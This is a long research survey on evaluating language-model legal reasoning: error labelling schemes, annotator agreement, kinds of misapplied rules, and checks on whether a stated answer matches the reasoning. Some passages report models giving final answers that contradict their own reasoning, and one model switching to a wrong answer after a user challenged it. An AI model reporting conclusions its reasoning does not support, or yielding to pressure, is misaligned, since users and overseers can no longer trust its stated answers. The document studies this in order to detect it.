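| 1. The question depends on where Marla lives and what she intends. | Correct |
| 2. Domicile is the state where a person lives with the intent to remain indefinitely. | Correct |
| 3. Marla came for a two-year course, was unsure about it, and might later work in Denver or in other states, including Montana. | Correct |
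| 4. Her lease is for six months, which indicates that she has no open-ended intention to stay. | Misinterpretation |
| 5. Her earlier domicile in Montana does not automatically make her domiciled there again, because present intent decides the matter and past domicile does not. | Correct |
| 6. She does not meet the test for Colorado, so she remains domiciled in Montana. | Wrong conclusion from false premises |

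Step 4 treats the end of the lease as the date Marla means to leave. On this reading, "indefinitely" requires something like a long-term commitment. But under the definition in the question, the lease shows only how long she has rented the apartment. If step 4 were instead that Marla has no definite plan to leave Denver, step 6 would have to be that she meets the test, and the answer would change to Colorado.

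A chain from Mistral contains a different misreading of the word, suggesting that intending to stay for the length of the course could be enough to make Colorado her domicile. By that standard, Acari would have been domiciled in California during the year of his acting job. Mistral still picked the right option, so marking only final answers would not have revealed the error.

The labels on the first chain also hide some unsupported inferences. Step 4 combines a correct fact about the lease with a conclusion drawn from it, and the annotators themselves note that the fact alone doesn't prove the conclusion. Because this inference comes before the last step, it counts as a faulty premise. The last step also has a gap. Failing the Colorado test leaves Marla in Montana only because an old domicile continues until a new one replaces it, and the chain never states that rule. Step 5 nearly contradicts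 the rule, but the annotators marked that step as correct.

### What the annotators found

The annotators found no error in 405 of the 537 premises (75%). They recorded 115 misinterpretations, 8 irrelevant premises and 8 factual hallucinations. A reader who checked only the facts against the question would therefore have missed most of the errors.

The conclusions were much worse:

| Model | No error | Right, false premises | Right, incomplete premises | Right, hallucinated content | Wrong, false premises | Wrong, incomplete premises |
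|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 59 | 11 |

The rows for Mistral and GPT-4-turbo each add up to 29 instead of 30. Another table in the paper lists one more error-free conclusion for Mistral (four instead of three) and one more faulty conclusion for GPT-4-turbo (14 instead of 13), so these are probably the missing entries.

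Of the 70 wrong conclusions listed, 59 came from false premises and 11 (about 16%) from incomplete ones. If both missing entries were also wrong conclusions from incomplete premises, that share would be 18%.

This 16% is best read as a minimum for the share of wrong conclusions that were also unsupported. True premises cannot entail a false conclusion, so the 11 wrong conclusions with true premises must all be unsupported if the annotators labelled them correctly. The other 59 include more unsupported conclusions, such as the $75,000 answer. The published counts don't show how many, because the annotators did not record whether each conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of whether those premises were true.

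The two groups also overlap. Leaving out part of the supplied law counts as a misinterpretation, which makes the premises "false", but it can equally make them "incomplete".

Chains with no premise error are more informative about inference. Leaving aside the three conclusions with hallucinated content, there were 47 such chains, and 11 of them (23%) still reached a wrong answer. GPT-4-turbo did so in 1 of 17, and the three weaker models together in 10 of 30. The samples are small, but GPT-4-turbo seems to have been better at drawing the right conclusion from correct premises, as well as at writing them.

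### The dispute over "correct" and "incomplete" premises

The 11 conclusions from incomplete premises include any that the annotators might otherwise have called "wrong conclusion from correct premises". Mishra and colleagues argue that the two labels are equivalent because, if correct premises lead to a wrong conclusion, either the premises were incomplete or the model failed to write down a key premise. But in their table of definitions, they describe the correct-premises case as one where "sufficient premises still result in an incorrect conclusion", which doesn't quite fit their argument because sufficient premises are not incomplete.

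The argument works for some chains. In one question, Perrone sues Margules in the fictional state of Acadia over a phone call Margules made from Montana. Acadia's statute covers only people who cause injury while physically present in the state, and the model correctly finds that it doesn't apply. The model then picks an option that also calls hearing the case unconstitutional, but the chain has no premise about the Constitution. Hearing the case would be constitutional, as the correct option states, because Margules deliberately contacted Acadia and the claim arose from that contact.

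It doesn't work for the invented lease, where the chain states the 30-day rule and both dates correctly but concludes that the notice was valid. The only possible missing premises in the file are that the dates are 24 days apart and that 24 is less than 30. Both follow by arithmetic from what the chain already states, and adding them would only make it more obvious that the notice was invalid.

The premises are sufficient whether or not writing out "24 is less than 30" would have led the model to the correct answer. Mishra and colleagues could reply that it would have, and perhaps they are right. Asking a model to write out such comparisons may be good practice. But a model can also fail to use the extra line, and someone could then say that it was missing a further premise, that notice shorter than the required period is invalid. Premises could be added in this way without end, so at some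 point the model has to draw the inference.

A more general objection to explaining bad inferences as missing premises is that any argument becomes valid if someone adds the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) recall this well-known problem in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, which studies enthymemes, or arguments with unstated parts. For the lease, the added premise would say that a letter arriving on 1 June gives at least 30 days' notice of leaving on 25 June, which is false. If annotators may add premises like that, every bad inference counts as an incomplete argument, and the label no longer separates incomplete arguments from bad ones. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore accept an added premise only if it fits a recognised pattern of argument, such as relying on someone in a position to know.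 A legal annotator could similarly require the missing premise to be a real rule of law or a fact in the file.

Errors like the one in the lease do occur. *LegalBench* reports that models sometimes stated that $50,000 is greater than $75,000. In another example, GPT-3.5 wrote that two parties were not "diverse" because they came from different states, which is what makes them diverse. Its final answer, that the federal court had no jurisdiction, was still right because the claim was for only $34,000.

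The merged category doesn't show how many of the 11 errors were of this kind. Both chains that Mishra and colleagues print under the label leave something out, but two examples are weak evidence about the other nine. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error may need different fixes. If a model omits a premise, a fuller search of the file or an instruction to cover every issue may help. Supplying more law won't help a model that has the rule and both dates but still gets the comparison wrong.

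### Keeping the two apart

An annotator can separate them by covering the conclusion and asking what the premises establish. This applies the previous section's test for entailment and contradiction to the model's own steps.

| Chain | What the premises establish | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, with both dates | The notice was invalid. | Wrong conclusion from correct premises |
| Lease, without the delivery date | Nothing about whether the notice was valid. | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises |
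| Perrone and Margules | The statute does not apply, but the constitutional question is open. | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises |

If the premises rule out the model's answer, no premise is missing and the inference is wrong. If they leave the answer open, the annotator should write down the missing premise and where it appears in the supplied text. An annotator who can't name one without restating the model's inference as a rule should reconsider whether a premise is missing.

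The same check would help with the 59 conclusions drawn from false premises. The annotator would assume the false premise is true and ask whether the conclusion follows. Each chain would then have one label for whether its premises are true and another for whether they support the conclusion, instead of a single label for both.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the categories separate, with one label for "right premise and wrong conclusion" and another for incomplete information. Parmar and Baral, two of Mishra's co-authors, also worked on this paper. Its annotators looked for a premise and a conclusion in every sentence instead of treating only the last step as a conclusion. Under that scheme, step 4 of the Marla chain would probably count as a correct premise about the lease followed by a wrong conclusion. When Tyagi and colleagues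 had GPT-4o apply the labels to 1,370 chains, wrong conclusions from right premises were among the most common errors.

Both men also contributed to *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a later study of altered logic puzzles. It distinguishes "insufficient evidence", where a premise is correct but inadequate, from "general logical fallacy", where the deduction is invalid. Insufficient evidence made up 24% to 27% of premise errors, depending on the model, and general logical fallacies made up 27% to 29% of conclusion errors. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o assigned these labels too, and it matched human annotators only 71% of the time.

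The distinction is easier to draw in puzzles because the clues are meant to be enough to solve them. In law, people can disagree about whether the premises are enough. Mishra and colleagues also had a practical reason to merge the labels, since their automated grader performed poorly at judging whether a chain's reasoning was sufficient. It was reasonable to simplify the grader for that reason, but human annotators could still have recorded the difference.

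### Who did the labelling, and how well they agreed

Two undergraduates and two graduate students labelled the chains and resolved discrepancies by checking one another's work at the end. Mishra and colleagues don't mention any legal training. Having Glannon's analysis to hand will have partly made up for any lack of training, but it may also have led the students to mark steps wrong for departing from his explanation. Accurate labelling took about 30 to 60 minutes per chain, or about 60 to 120 hours for all 120 chains if one person labelled each.

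To measure agreement, three of the annotators separately labelled the same 10 chains. Cohen's kappa was 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813 for the three pairs. The average was 0.819, which is conventionally considered almost perfect agreement. But all 10 chains came from Mistral, whose errors may have been easier to spot than those of a stronger model. Only 3 of Mistral's 30 conclusions were labelled "wrong conclusion from incomplete premises", so a sample of 10 would contain about one. The average therefore provides almost no evidence about whether annotators agree on that label.

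Agreement on a rare label needs to be reported separately, because overall agreement can be high even when annotators seldom agree on which items have that label. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 conclusions as incomplete, but only one conclusion is marked by both. They agree on 92 of the 100, including 91 that neither marked, yet kappa is only about 0.16. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports a similar result. Its three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but kappa was 0.14. The study attributes the low value to one label being so common. With so few cases of the rarer label, neither figure shows whether annotators can recognise it reliably.

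Other studies suggest that people agree less when they judge something that isn't written down. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students labelled 480 model outputs about Vietnamese law using nine categories of error, with a kappa of 0.72. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages from court decisions applied a legal article without citing it. They agreed 66.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.33. Pastor and Oostdijk report 0.516 on a similar measure for judging whether a tweet leaves part of its argument unstated. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but deciding that a chain lacks a premise is also a judgement about something unwritten, so agreement on that label could well be closer to the two lower figures than to 0.819.

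## Finding where a correct rule was misapplied

Once a grader has marked a conclusion as unsupported, the next job is to find the inference that failed. The simplest way is to read the chain from the top and check whether each step follows from the supplied text and the steps before it. The first step that doesn't is the one to examine, because later steps may only repeat its error.

Most published examples show one of six errors. A model can get a rule's scope or condition wrong, reverse an exception, drop an intermediate finding, leave out the rule that combines partial results, apply a general rule instead of a more specific one, or miscount.

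### Misjudged scope or condition

A rule's scope is the range of cases it covers, and a condition is something that must be true before the rule takes effect. *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, by Calais, Santos and colleagues, gives an example from the Brazilian bar exam in which a public body wants to buy common goods such as stationery. Law 12,462/2011 offers a faster purchasing procedure, but only for the purposes it lists. Jurema-7B, a small model trained on Brazilian law, treated the procedure as covering common goods in general and recommended it.

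The prompt gave the law's number but not its text, so the model had to rely on what it learned in training. It may have recalled the law's scope incorrectly, rather than misapplying a correct rule by misjudging whether the case fell within that scope.

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors of knowledge from errors in applying it. They had a language model write 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean, each requiring the same knowledge as an existing exam question but more work to answer. In the lower-level questions, one rule applies, and the model must judge whether the case meets its condition. In the upper-level questions, two or more rules compete for the same case. GPT-5.4 then read the reasoning behind 514 wrong answers from three Korean models and assigned each a main cause.

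| Cause of the wrong answer | One rule applies | Rules compete |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged scope or condition of a correctly stated rule | 70 | 218 |
| Other failures to apply knowledge | 10 | 72 |
| Missing or incorrect knowledge | 30 | 77 |
| Invalid output or defective question | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 119 | 395 |

Application failures (the first two rows) made up 67.2% of wrong answers at the lower level and 73.4% at the upper. Misjudged scope or condition alone accounted for more than half at both levels.

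All these answers come from the study's "Closed" condition, in which the prompt contained only the question and the options. The models therefore had to recall the rule, and "correctly stated" means that GPT-5.4 labeled the recalled rule as correct.

Kim and colleagues also tested the three models with three statements of the relevant knowledge in the prompt. The models' combined wrong answers fell from 119 to 31 at the lower level and from 395 to 203 at the upper. Even if the statements corrected every error from the last two causes, they must also have corrected at least 49 of the 80 application failures at the lower level and 87 of the 290 at the upper. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt without the statements, but many apparent misapplications seem to have depended on how well the model remembered the rule.

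Only 27 of the 287 questions concern law and administration, compared with 105 on language and culture, and the study doesn't break down the causes by subject. It is therefore stronger evidence that misjudged conditions are common in general than that they are common in reasoning about statutes or contracts.

### Reversed exceptions

A model can identify an exception correctly and still apply it backwards. In one test scenario, unpaid fees earn interest unless the parties have an effective written forbearance agreement, which is a creditor's promise to hold off on collecting a debt. The file contains only an email promising to send a draft later. There is no agreement, so the exception doesn't apply and the fees earn interest. The model correctly stated that there was no agreement, but gave this as the reason no interest was due.

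Rewriting the rule without "unless" makes the fault easier to see. If there is no written agreement, the fees earn interest.

The scenario comes from *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can find and combine several rules. Yu and colleagues extracted short if-then rules from policy reports, contracts, how-to guides and narrative texts, and kept 200 of them. A language model complicated each one over five rounds, for example by adding a condition, an exception or a conflicting rule. Each original rule ended up with four versions, and the average length grew from 18 words to 71. The same model then wrote 96 scenarios, averaging about 750 words. Each question depends on five rules, which the model under test has to find in a pool of 200.

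Across 11 models, rules with an added exception had the lowest success rate of the six kinds of change, at 34.6%, but the highest rate, for rules with an added conflict, was only 42.7%. A rule also counts as a failure if the model never cites it, so the 34.6% reflects overlooked rules as well as reversed exceptions.

### Lost findings and missing rules

In a longer analysis, the answer to one question often partly determines the answer to the next. A model working on the invented lease might correctly find that the notice was invalid, then calculate the final rent as if the tenancy had ended on 25 June. The finding and the arithmetic could each be correct when checked separately.

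Yu and colleagues give an example. One party has corrected a disclosure, and under rule 83 the correction blocks any notification or escalation. The model should have used that finding in two later questions, one about documenting an invention (rule 54) and one about an amendment (rule 68). Instead, it applied rule 83, treated the matter as closed, and worked through rules 54 and 68 as though they were unrelated to it. Each part reads plausibly, so a grader who compared each one only with its own rule might pass all three. To catch the error, the grader has to list what each later step needs from the earlier ones and check that the model used it.

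In another of their cases, the model correctly applied several rules about a plan's financial exposure but omitted rule 117, which turns the resulting findings into definite duties to pay premiums and provide corrective funding. It therefore described the duties as pending when they were already due. Under the labels in the previous section, this is a conclusion from incomplete premises, whereas the disclosure case is a bad inference because the finding the model needed was already in its chain.

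Yu and colleagues scored each answer out of 100, with points for the final answer and for the reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same kind of text (53.8), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when the sources were mixed (50.3). The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, so both models might do better in normal use. The next table shows how often each kind of error occurred, and one answer can contain several kinds.

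| Error | All 1,056 answers | Answers that cited all five relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a relevant rule | 72.2% | – |
| Misapplied a cited rule | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Failed to connect the steps | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Final answer inconsistent or wrong | 64.2% | 66.3% |

The right-hand column, which covers about 290 answers, is more useful here because those models had found the rules. Three-quarters of the answers still failed to connect the steps. However, this category includes answers that skip an intermediate finding, so a short but correct answer could fail. Citing an irrelevant sixth rule seems to count as misapplying a rule, because the underlying score divides the number of correct applications by the number of rules cited.

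The average score fell as the chains got longer, from 68.1 when the longest line of dependent steps had two steps to 40.0 when it had three and 31.2 when it had four. Searching the pool for relevant rules explains only part of the difficulty. When MiniMax-M2.7 received just the five relevant rules, its score rose from 25.4 to 40.5, but it still lost most of the points.

### Combining results under fixed rules

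In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested the same ability with much simpler materials. They reduced US trade secret cases to lists of factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. A lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent looks for distinctions, which are differences that make the precedent a poor guide to the current case.

In the study's terms, a distinction between a precedent and the current case is significant only if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. Suppose the winner in the precedent made its staff sign confidentiality agreements and the current claimant did not. The claimant can downplay this distinction if it protected the secret in another way, such as by restricting access. If it did not, the other side can emphasise the distinction. Both moves may be possible at once, because a fact may bear on several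 legal concerns.

The models received these definitions and a diagram linking the factors to legal concerns and issues. A program worked out the right answers. There were three tasks, with 253 items each:

1. List the distinctions. Every model scored 100%.
2. Decide whether the lawyers could emphasise or downplay one given distinction. The five reasoning models scored from 64.82% to 92.09%.
3. List all the significant distinctions. The same models scored from 11.46% to 33.99%.

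In one item of the third task, gpt-oss-120b listed the four distinctions correctly. It then called one of them significant because it found no fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue. The precedent did contain such a fact, but that fact supported the issue through an intermediate concern, and the model missed the connection.

The low scores in the third task partly reflect strict marking, since one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Qwen3 with reasoning scored 78.66% in the second task. If it judged each of four distinctions that accurately, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 38% of the time. It scored 33.99% in the third task, the highest of any model. The same calculation for GPT-5, which scored 92.09% in the second task, gives about 72%. GPT-5 did no better than Qwen3 in the third task, so its low score when it had to do all the work at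 once must have had some cause besides accumulated errors on single distinctions.

Models also tended to write more reasoning when they were wrong. In the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall into inefficient loops. A simpler explanation is that hard items take longer and produce more errors. Reasoning helped overall, since without it Qwen3 scored only 30.04% in the second task and 0% in the third. An unusually long chain of reasoning may be a reason to check an answer more carefully, but shortening the chain wouldn't necessarily improve the answer.

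### General rules, special rules and wrong rules

Lawyers usually apply a specific rule over a general one. In another of the bar exam questions, a state environmental law conflicts with a later federal law that sets general standards. Under a specific provision of Brazil's constitution, the federal law suspends the conflicting parts of the state law. Jurema-7B instead applied a broad principle that the stricter environmental standard always prevails. Such a principle can sound legally correct, so a grader should check whether the supplied text contains a more specific rule for the same situation.

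In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) counted a wider group of wrong-rule errors, in which a model applied the wrong statute, subsection or fee schedule. Their 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, and every prompt includes the rules. In part of the study, models translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The researchers found the errors by comparing this code with a reference program, but only for hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt.

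In each cell below, the first figure is for prompts that included worked examples and the second is for prompts without them.

| Type of case | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Numerical error | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing law | 96.8% / 93.5% | – | – | 3.2% / 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6% / 77.3% | 11.5% / – | – | 42.3% / 22.7% |
| Tax, yes-or-no questions | 55% / 47% | 45% / 42% | – / 12% | – |
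| Tax, amounts owed | 31% / 35% | 42% / 52% | 22% / 13% | 6% / – |
| Airline baggage fees | – / 12% | – / 6% | 100% / 75% | – / 7% |

Wrong rules dominate in housing law, while wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status, are the most common error in calculating tax. Dou and colleagues describe factual errors as particularly prominent in the tax cases generally, but wrong rules were slightly more common in the yes-or-no tax questions. A wrong fact is a faulty premise, not a misapplication of a correct rule.

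The wrong-rule category probably also includes many misjudged conditions. Dou and colleagues mention misread eligibility criteria when they discuss this category. The hard housing cases also include only 588 tokens of statute on average, perhaps 450 words, so a model may often have found the right provision and misread it.

### Miscounting and miscalculating

In the invented lease, the model makes the simplest error of this kind by treating 24 days as enough for a 30-day period. Harder examples occur in tax law, where some deductions shrink as income rises. A model can cite the right section and the right income but still get the reduction wrong.

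Numerical errors were the main problem in the airline cases, where the code often had the correct fee schedule and bag types but mishandled a threshold or counted bags the wrong way. Prolog does the arithmetic itself, so the errors were in the formulas the model wrote. A model that reasons in ordinary prose can also get the arithmetic wrong, and the table doesn't show how often that happens. A grader should check both the formula and the result, preferably by redoing the calculation.

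### Errors that remain when the rules are correct

None of these studies keeps the premises correct throughout and observes how the model uses them. The bar exam experiment by Calais and colleagues, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, comes closest. It uses 3,123 multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation written by law professors for exam candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided each explanation into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. The researchers then gave these parts to 17 models in stages, with each stage adding to the earlier ones. They gave the law's number in a separate stage before the text of the rules.

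These are the accuracy figures for seven of the models:

| Model | Question only | Facts, issue and law's number | Rules added | Application added | Conclusion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 95% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 85% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 74% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 67% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
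| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 64% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Jurema-7B | 67% | 59% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 74% |

Giving the models the law's content helped a great deal, while giving them its number helped little, which means that many of the original errors came from not knowing the rule. With the rules in the prompt, the GPT-5.2 versions got at most 3% of questions wrong, while the other models got between 5% and 34% wrong.

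Not all of those remaining errors are misapplications. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 34% of questions when it had the rules, and still wrong on 26% when it also had the conclusion and only had to match it to one of four options. Gemma 3 27B's errors, however, fell from 12% with the rules to 3% when the prompt also explained how they applied to the facts, so most of its remaining difficulty was with rule application.

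These models struggled with electoral law mainly because they didn't know the rules, but in criminal law they also had trouble applying them. The models' average accuracy on electoral law rose from 53% to 83% when they were given the rules, and an explanation of how to apply them added nothing. In criminal law, average accuracy rose from 54% to only 65% with the rules, then to 82% with the explanation.

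Models sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one when given extra help. Calais and colleagues propose a stricter score, called stable accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right at every stage. This lowers the scores of some mid-sized models by up to 30 percentage points. Some of the drop is inevitable, because a model that answers the same question eight times has more chances to make a mistake.

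The experiment has two limits as a test of rule application. A professor chose the relevant rules while explaining the right answer, so the model can't make the wrong-rule errors that were common in the housing cases. The GPT-5.2 figures may also rest on fewer questions than the others, because the published margins of error for its stability scores are wider than those for Sabiá-3.1, a Brazilian model, even though Sabiá-3.1's performance varied more between stages.

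### Why the percentages are not comparable

It would be tempting to rank the six faults by frequency, but the studies count different things.

| Study | What the percentages are shares of | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers from three models, with one main cause each | The model's memory |
| Yu and colleagues | All answers from 11 models, with several errors possible in each | A pool of 200 rules |
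| Dou and colleagues | Errors in hard cases that three models always failed | The prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | Items answered exactly right | Definitions and a diagram in the prompt |
| Calais and colleagues | Questions answered correctly at each stage | Memory at first, then the prompt |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the reported rate of application failures. On questions with competing rules, the Korean models had 290 such failures, which were 73.4% of their wrong answers and 46% of all their answers.

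The studies also categorize errors differently. If a model overlooks a special rule and applies a general one, Yu and colleagues would record a missed rule and possibly several other errors, Dou and colleagues would record a single wrong rule, and Kim and colleagues might call it a misjudged scope. The materials range from program code to written reasoning, and from real statutes to rules that a language model invented. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions within one study, such as short chains with long ones, but they don't measure how often a model will misapply a rule in an ordinary contract review.

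### Models from autumn 2026

Kim and colleagues tested two models from autumn 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the relevant knowledge in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered all 78 questions where only one rule applied, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed one. Both made more errors when rules competed. On those 209 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol made 12 errors and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 22. The three Korean models made between 51 and 78 errors on the same 209 questions.

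The researchers then added statements about how the pieces of knowledge relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception. Errors fell to 6 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that about half of the remaining errors were in choosing or applying the rule, although the change for GPT-6.1 Sol was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol may have had an advantage, because an earlier model from the same company, GPT-5.5, wrote and checked the questions.

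These models therefore still misapply correct rules, but much less often, at least on short questions that are mostly not about law. The longer scenarios are a harder test, in which models lost intermediate findings and left out combining rules. Yu and colleagues ran those scenarios only on earlier models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how often the newest models make those errors.

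## Checking that the stated answer matches the reasoning

Sometimes a model applies the rule correctly and reaches the right result in its reasoning, but then states the opposite answer. In the invented lease, the model might count 24 days, fewer than the required 30, and conclude that the notice came too late, yet end with "Answer: valid".

A mismatch between the reasoning and the stated answer is the easiest kind of unsupported conclusion to test for, because the checker needs to know very little law. They only have to work out which answer the reasoning supports and compare it with the answer the model gave.

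### Hiding the answer

A reader who already knows the model's answer may read it back into the reasoning. The basic test therefore hides it:

1. Remove the final answer, along with any sentence that only announces it.
2. Give the remaining text to a reader, who can be a person or another model, with a list of the possible answers.
3. Ask which answer the reasoning supports, and allow "inconclusive" as a reply.
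4. Compare the reader's choice with the model's answer.

Ovalle and colleagues used this procedure on general-knowledge questions. Two people working separately chose the same answer 80% of the time (kappa = 0.7). They agreed on whether the reasoning was logically coherent 69.7% of the time (kappa = 0.39), so people seem to judge which answer the reasoning supports more reliably than whether the reasoning is good.

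Whoever runs the check must decide how much the reader sees besides the reasoning. Ovalle and colleagues showed their readers the question, which lets a knowledgeable reader fill in the right answer from memory. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, another study from outside law, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave their reader only the reasoning and the permitted answer letters. A legal reader needs to know what "valid" refers to, but doesn't need the statute or the file at this stage.

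Readers also make mistakes. In one example from Ovalle and colleagues, a model was asked where population growth has been greatest. The model rejected options A, B and C in its reasoning, accepted D, and answered D. The grading model nevertheless identified A as the answer the reasoning supported. The paper presents this as a case of unsupported claims, since the reasoning cited no population data, but the mismatch was the grader's error. When a model is the reader, looking at the flagged chains before counting them can catch such errors.

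The study's published rates may also leave out inconclusive reasoning. The researchers kept only cases with a valid letter from A to D. If they also applied this rule to the grader's replies, they removed every "inconclusive" reply, and the rates cover only reasoning that pointed to a different answer.

### Slips, reversals and vague reasoning

A mismatch can mean three different things, which call for different responses. These versions of the lease chain all end with the answer "valid":

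| Kind of mismatch | Last lines of the reasoning | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Copying slip | The letter came 24 days before the tenant left, which is less than 30, so the notice was too late. | Invalid |
| Late reversal | The letter seems to have arrived in time. On a recount, it came only 24 days before the tenant left, which is too late. | Invalid |
| Vague reasoning | The lease sets a notice period, so the timing of the letter matters. | Inconclusive |

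If the model miscopied its conclusion into the answer, the checker can usually see what the answer should have been. If the model reversed its view late in the reasoning, the checker has to look more closely, because either view might be right. The model may also change its view in the answer itself, for example by adding that the landlord accepted short notice. The checker then has to find out whether the file contains that fact. If the reasoning is too vague to give a result, someone has to apply the rule again.

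Li and colleagues give an example that looks like a copying slip. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was asked where in the throat and mouth tonsillar tissue is found. After a user asked "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning ended with "The answer is C", which was correct, but its reply gave D. The user's challenge may have prompted the switch, rather than a miscopy, even though the reasoning doesn't show it.

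*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) gives an example from AI safety tests of a late reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked at which stage of its development it would expect to see a piece of build configuration. Its reasoning favoured pretraining, then switched to testing and evaluation in the last paragraph, but its stated answer was pretraining. However, Google supplies only a summary of this model's reasoning, so the full version may have switched again.

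Ovalle and colleagues illustrate vague reasoning with a chain about the share of the world's population living in poorer countries in 1997. The chain gives "40% or 55%" as possible answers and includes a statement that more data is necessary. The grader correctly marked it as inconclusive.

Vague reasoning can be harder to notice when it is full of accurate detail. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models factual questions and showed them documents containing false answers. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, while another instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The two pieces of reasoning in these pairs were almost as similar (0.784 on a scale where 1 means identical) as in pairs where the answer stayed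 the same (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then accepted in one reply that he was a politician and rejected the claim in the other. The two texts did differ on this point. In the first, the model allowed that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and in the second, it noted that the claim didn't fit what it knew. A measure of overall similarity gives little weight to one such sentence, just as it would barely separate "the notice was valid" from "the notice was invalid". The result therefore shows that most of a chain can consist of facts that fit either answer, but not that the same reasoning supported both.

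GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became clearly less similar when its answer changed, though each model had only 3 to 13 pairs in which the answer changed. A legal checker can use the same idea by testing whether the opposite verdict could follow the same text unedited. If it could, the text recites the rules and facts without applying the rules to the facts.

Santano uses a finer division into six kinds and assigns the first that fits, in this order:

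1. Absent reasoning doesn't engage with the question.
2. Contradictory reasoning argues for incompatible results.
3. Apparent confusion never builds towards a result.
4. Reasoning reversal points one way while the answer goes another.
5. Reasoning abandonment raises considerations that the answer ignores.
6. Perfunctory reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer.

The fourth kind includes copying slips and late reversals, and most of the other kinds are ways of being vague or incomplete. Santano had Claude Opus 4.6 apply the scheme to 60 test transcripts with the answer visible. Many of the transcripts had been edited to contain a known fault. Of the transcripts the model flagged, 96% were inconsistent, and it flagged 71% of all the inconsistent ones. It didn't correctly label any of the five examples of contradictory reasoning.

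Between 0% and 26% of unedited transcripts from three models were flagged, depending on the model and the test. Most were flagged for perfunctory or absent reasoning, and reversals were much less common. One transcript flagged for absent reasoning had an empty reasoning field, which may mean only that the system didn't record or display any. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often answers contradict the reasoning.

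### German law questions

The main evidence from law comes from *BenGER*, in which Nagl and colleagues tested 12 systems on German law. Six were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other six were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The questions came from three collections:

- 581 exam cases from a German journal for law students, with expert solutions.
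- 15 new exam-style cases for an event called the Benchathon, where participants also wrote 220 solutions, 155 of them with AI help.
- 531 new short questions on basic legal principles, each requiring a yes-or-no answer and a brief explanation.

GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers against the expert solutions. It awarded up to 100 points, using ten dimensions for the exam cases and four for the short questions.

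| Dimension | Exam cases | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 | 40 |
| Legal knowledge | 15 | 25 |
| *Subsumtion* (rule application) | 15 | 25 |
| Spotting the issues | 10 | – |
| Choosing the legal basis | 10 | – |
| Depth on the main problems | 10 | – |
| Method | 10 | – |
| Organisation | 5 | – |
| Terminology (clarity in short questions) | 3 | 10 |
| Citations and care | 2 | – |

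Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score on the published exam cases, 61.8 points, and reached the pass mark of 50 in 83% of them. Llama 4 averaged 36.1 points and passed 4%. People averaged 50.0 points on the Benchathon cases without AI and 65.7 with it. Yes-or-no accuracy on the short questions ranged from 69% to 83%.

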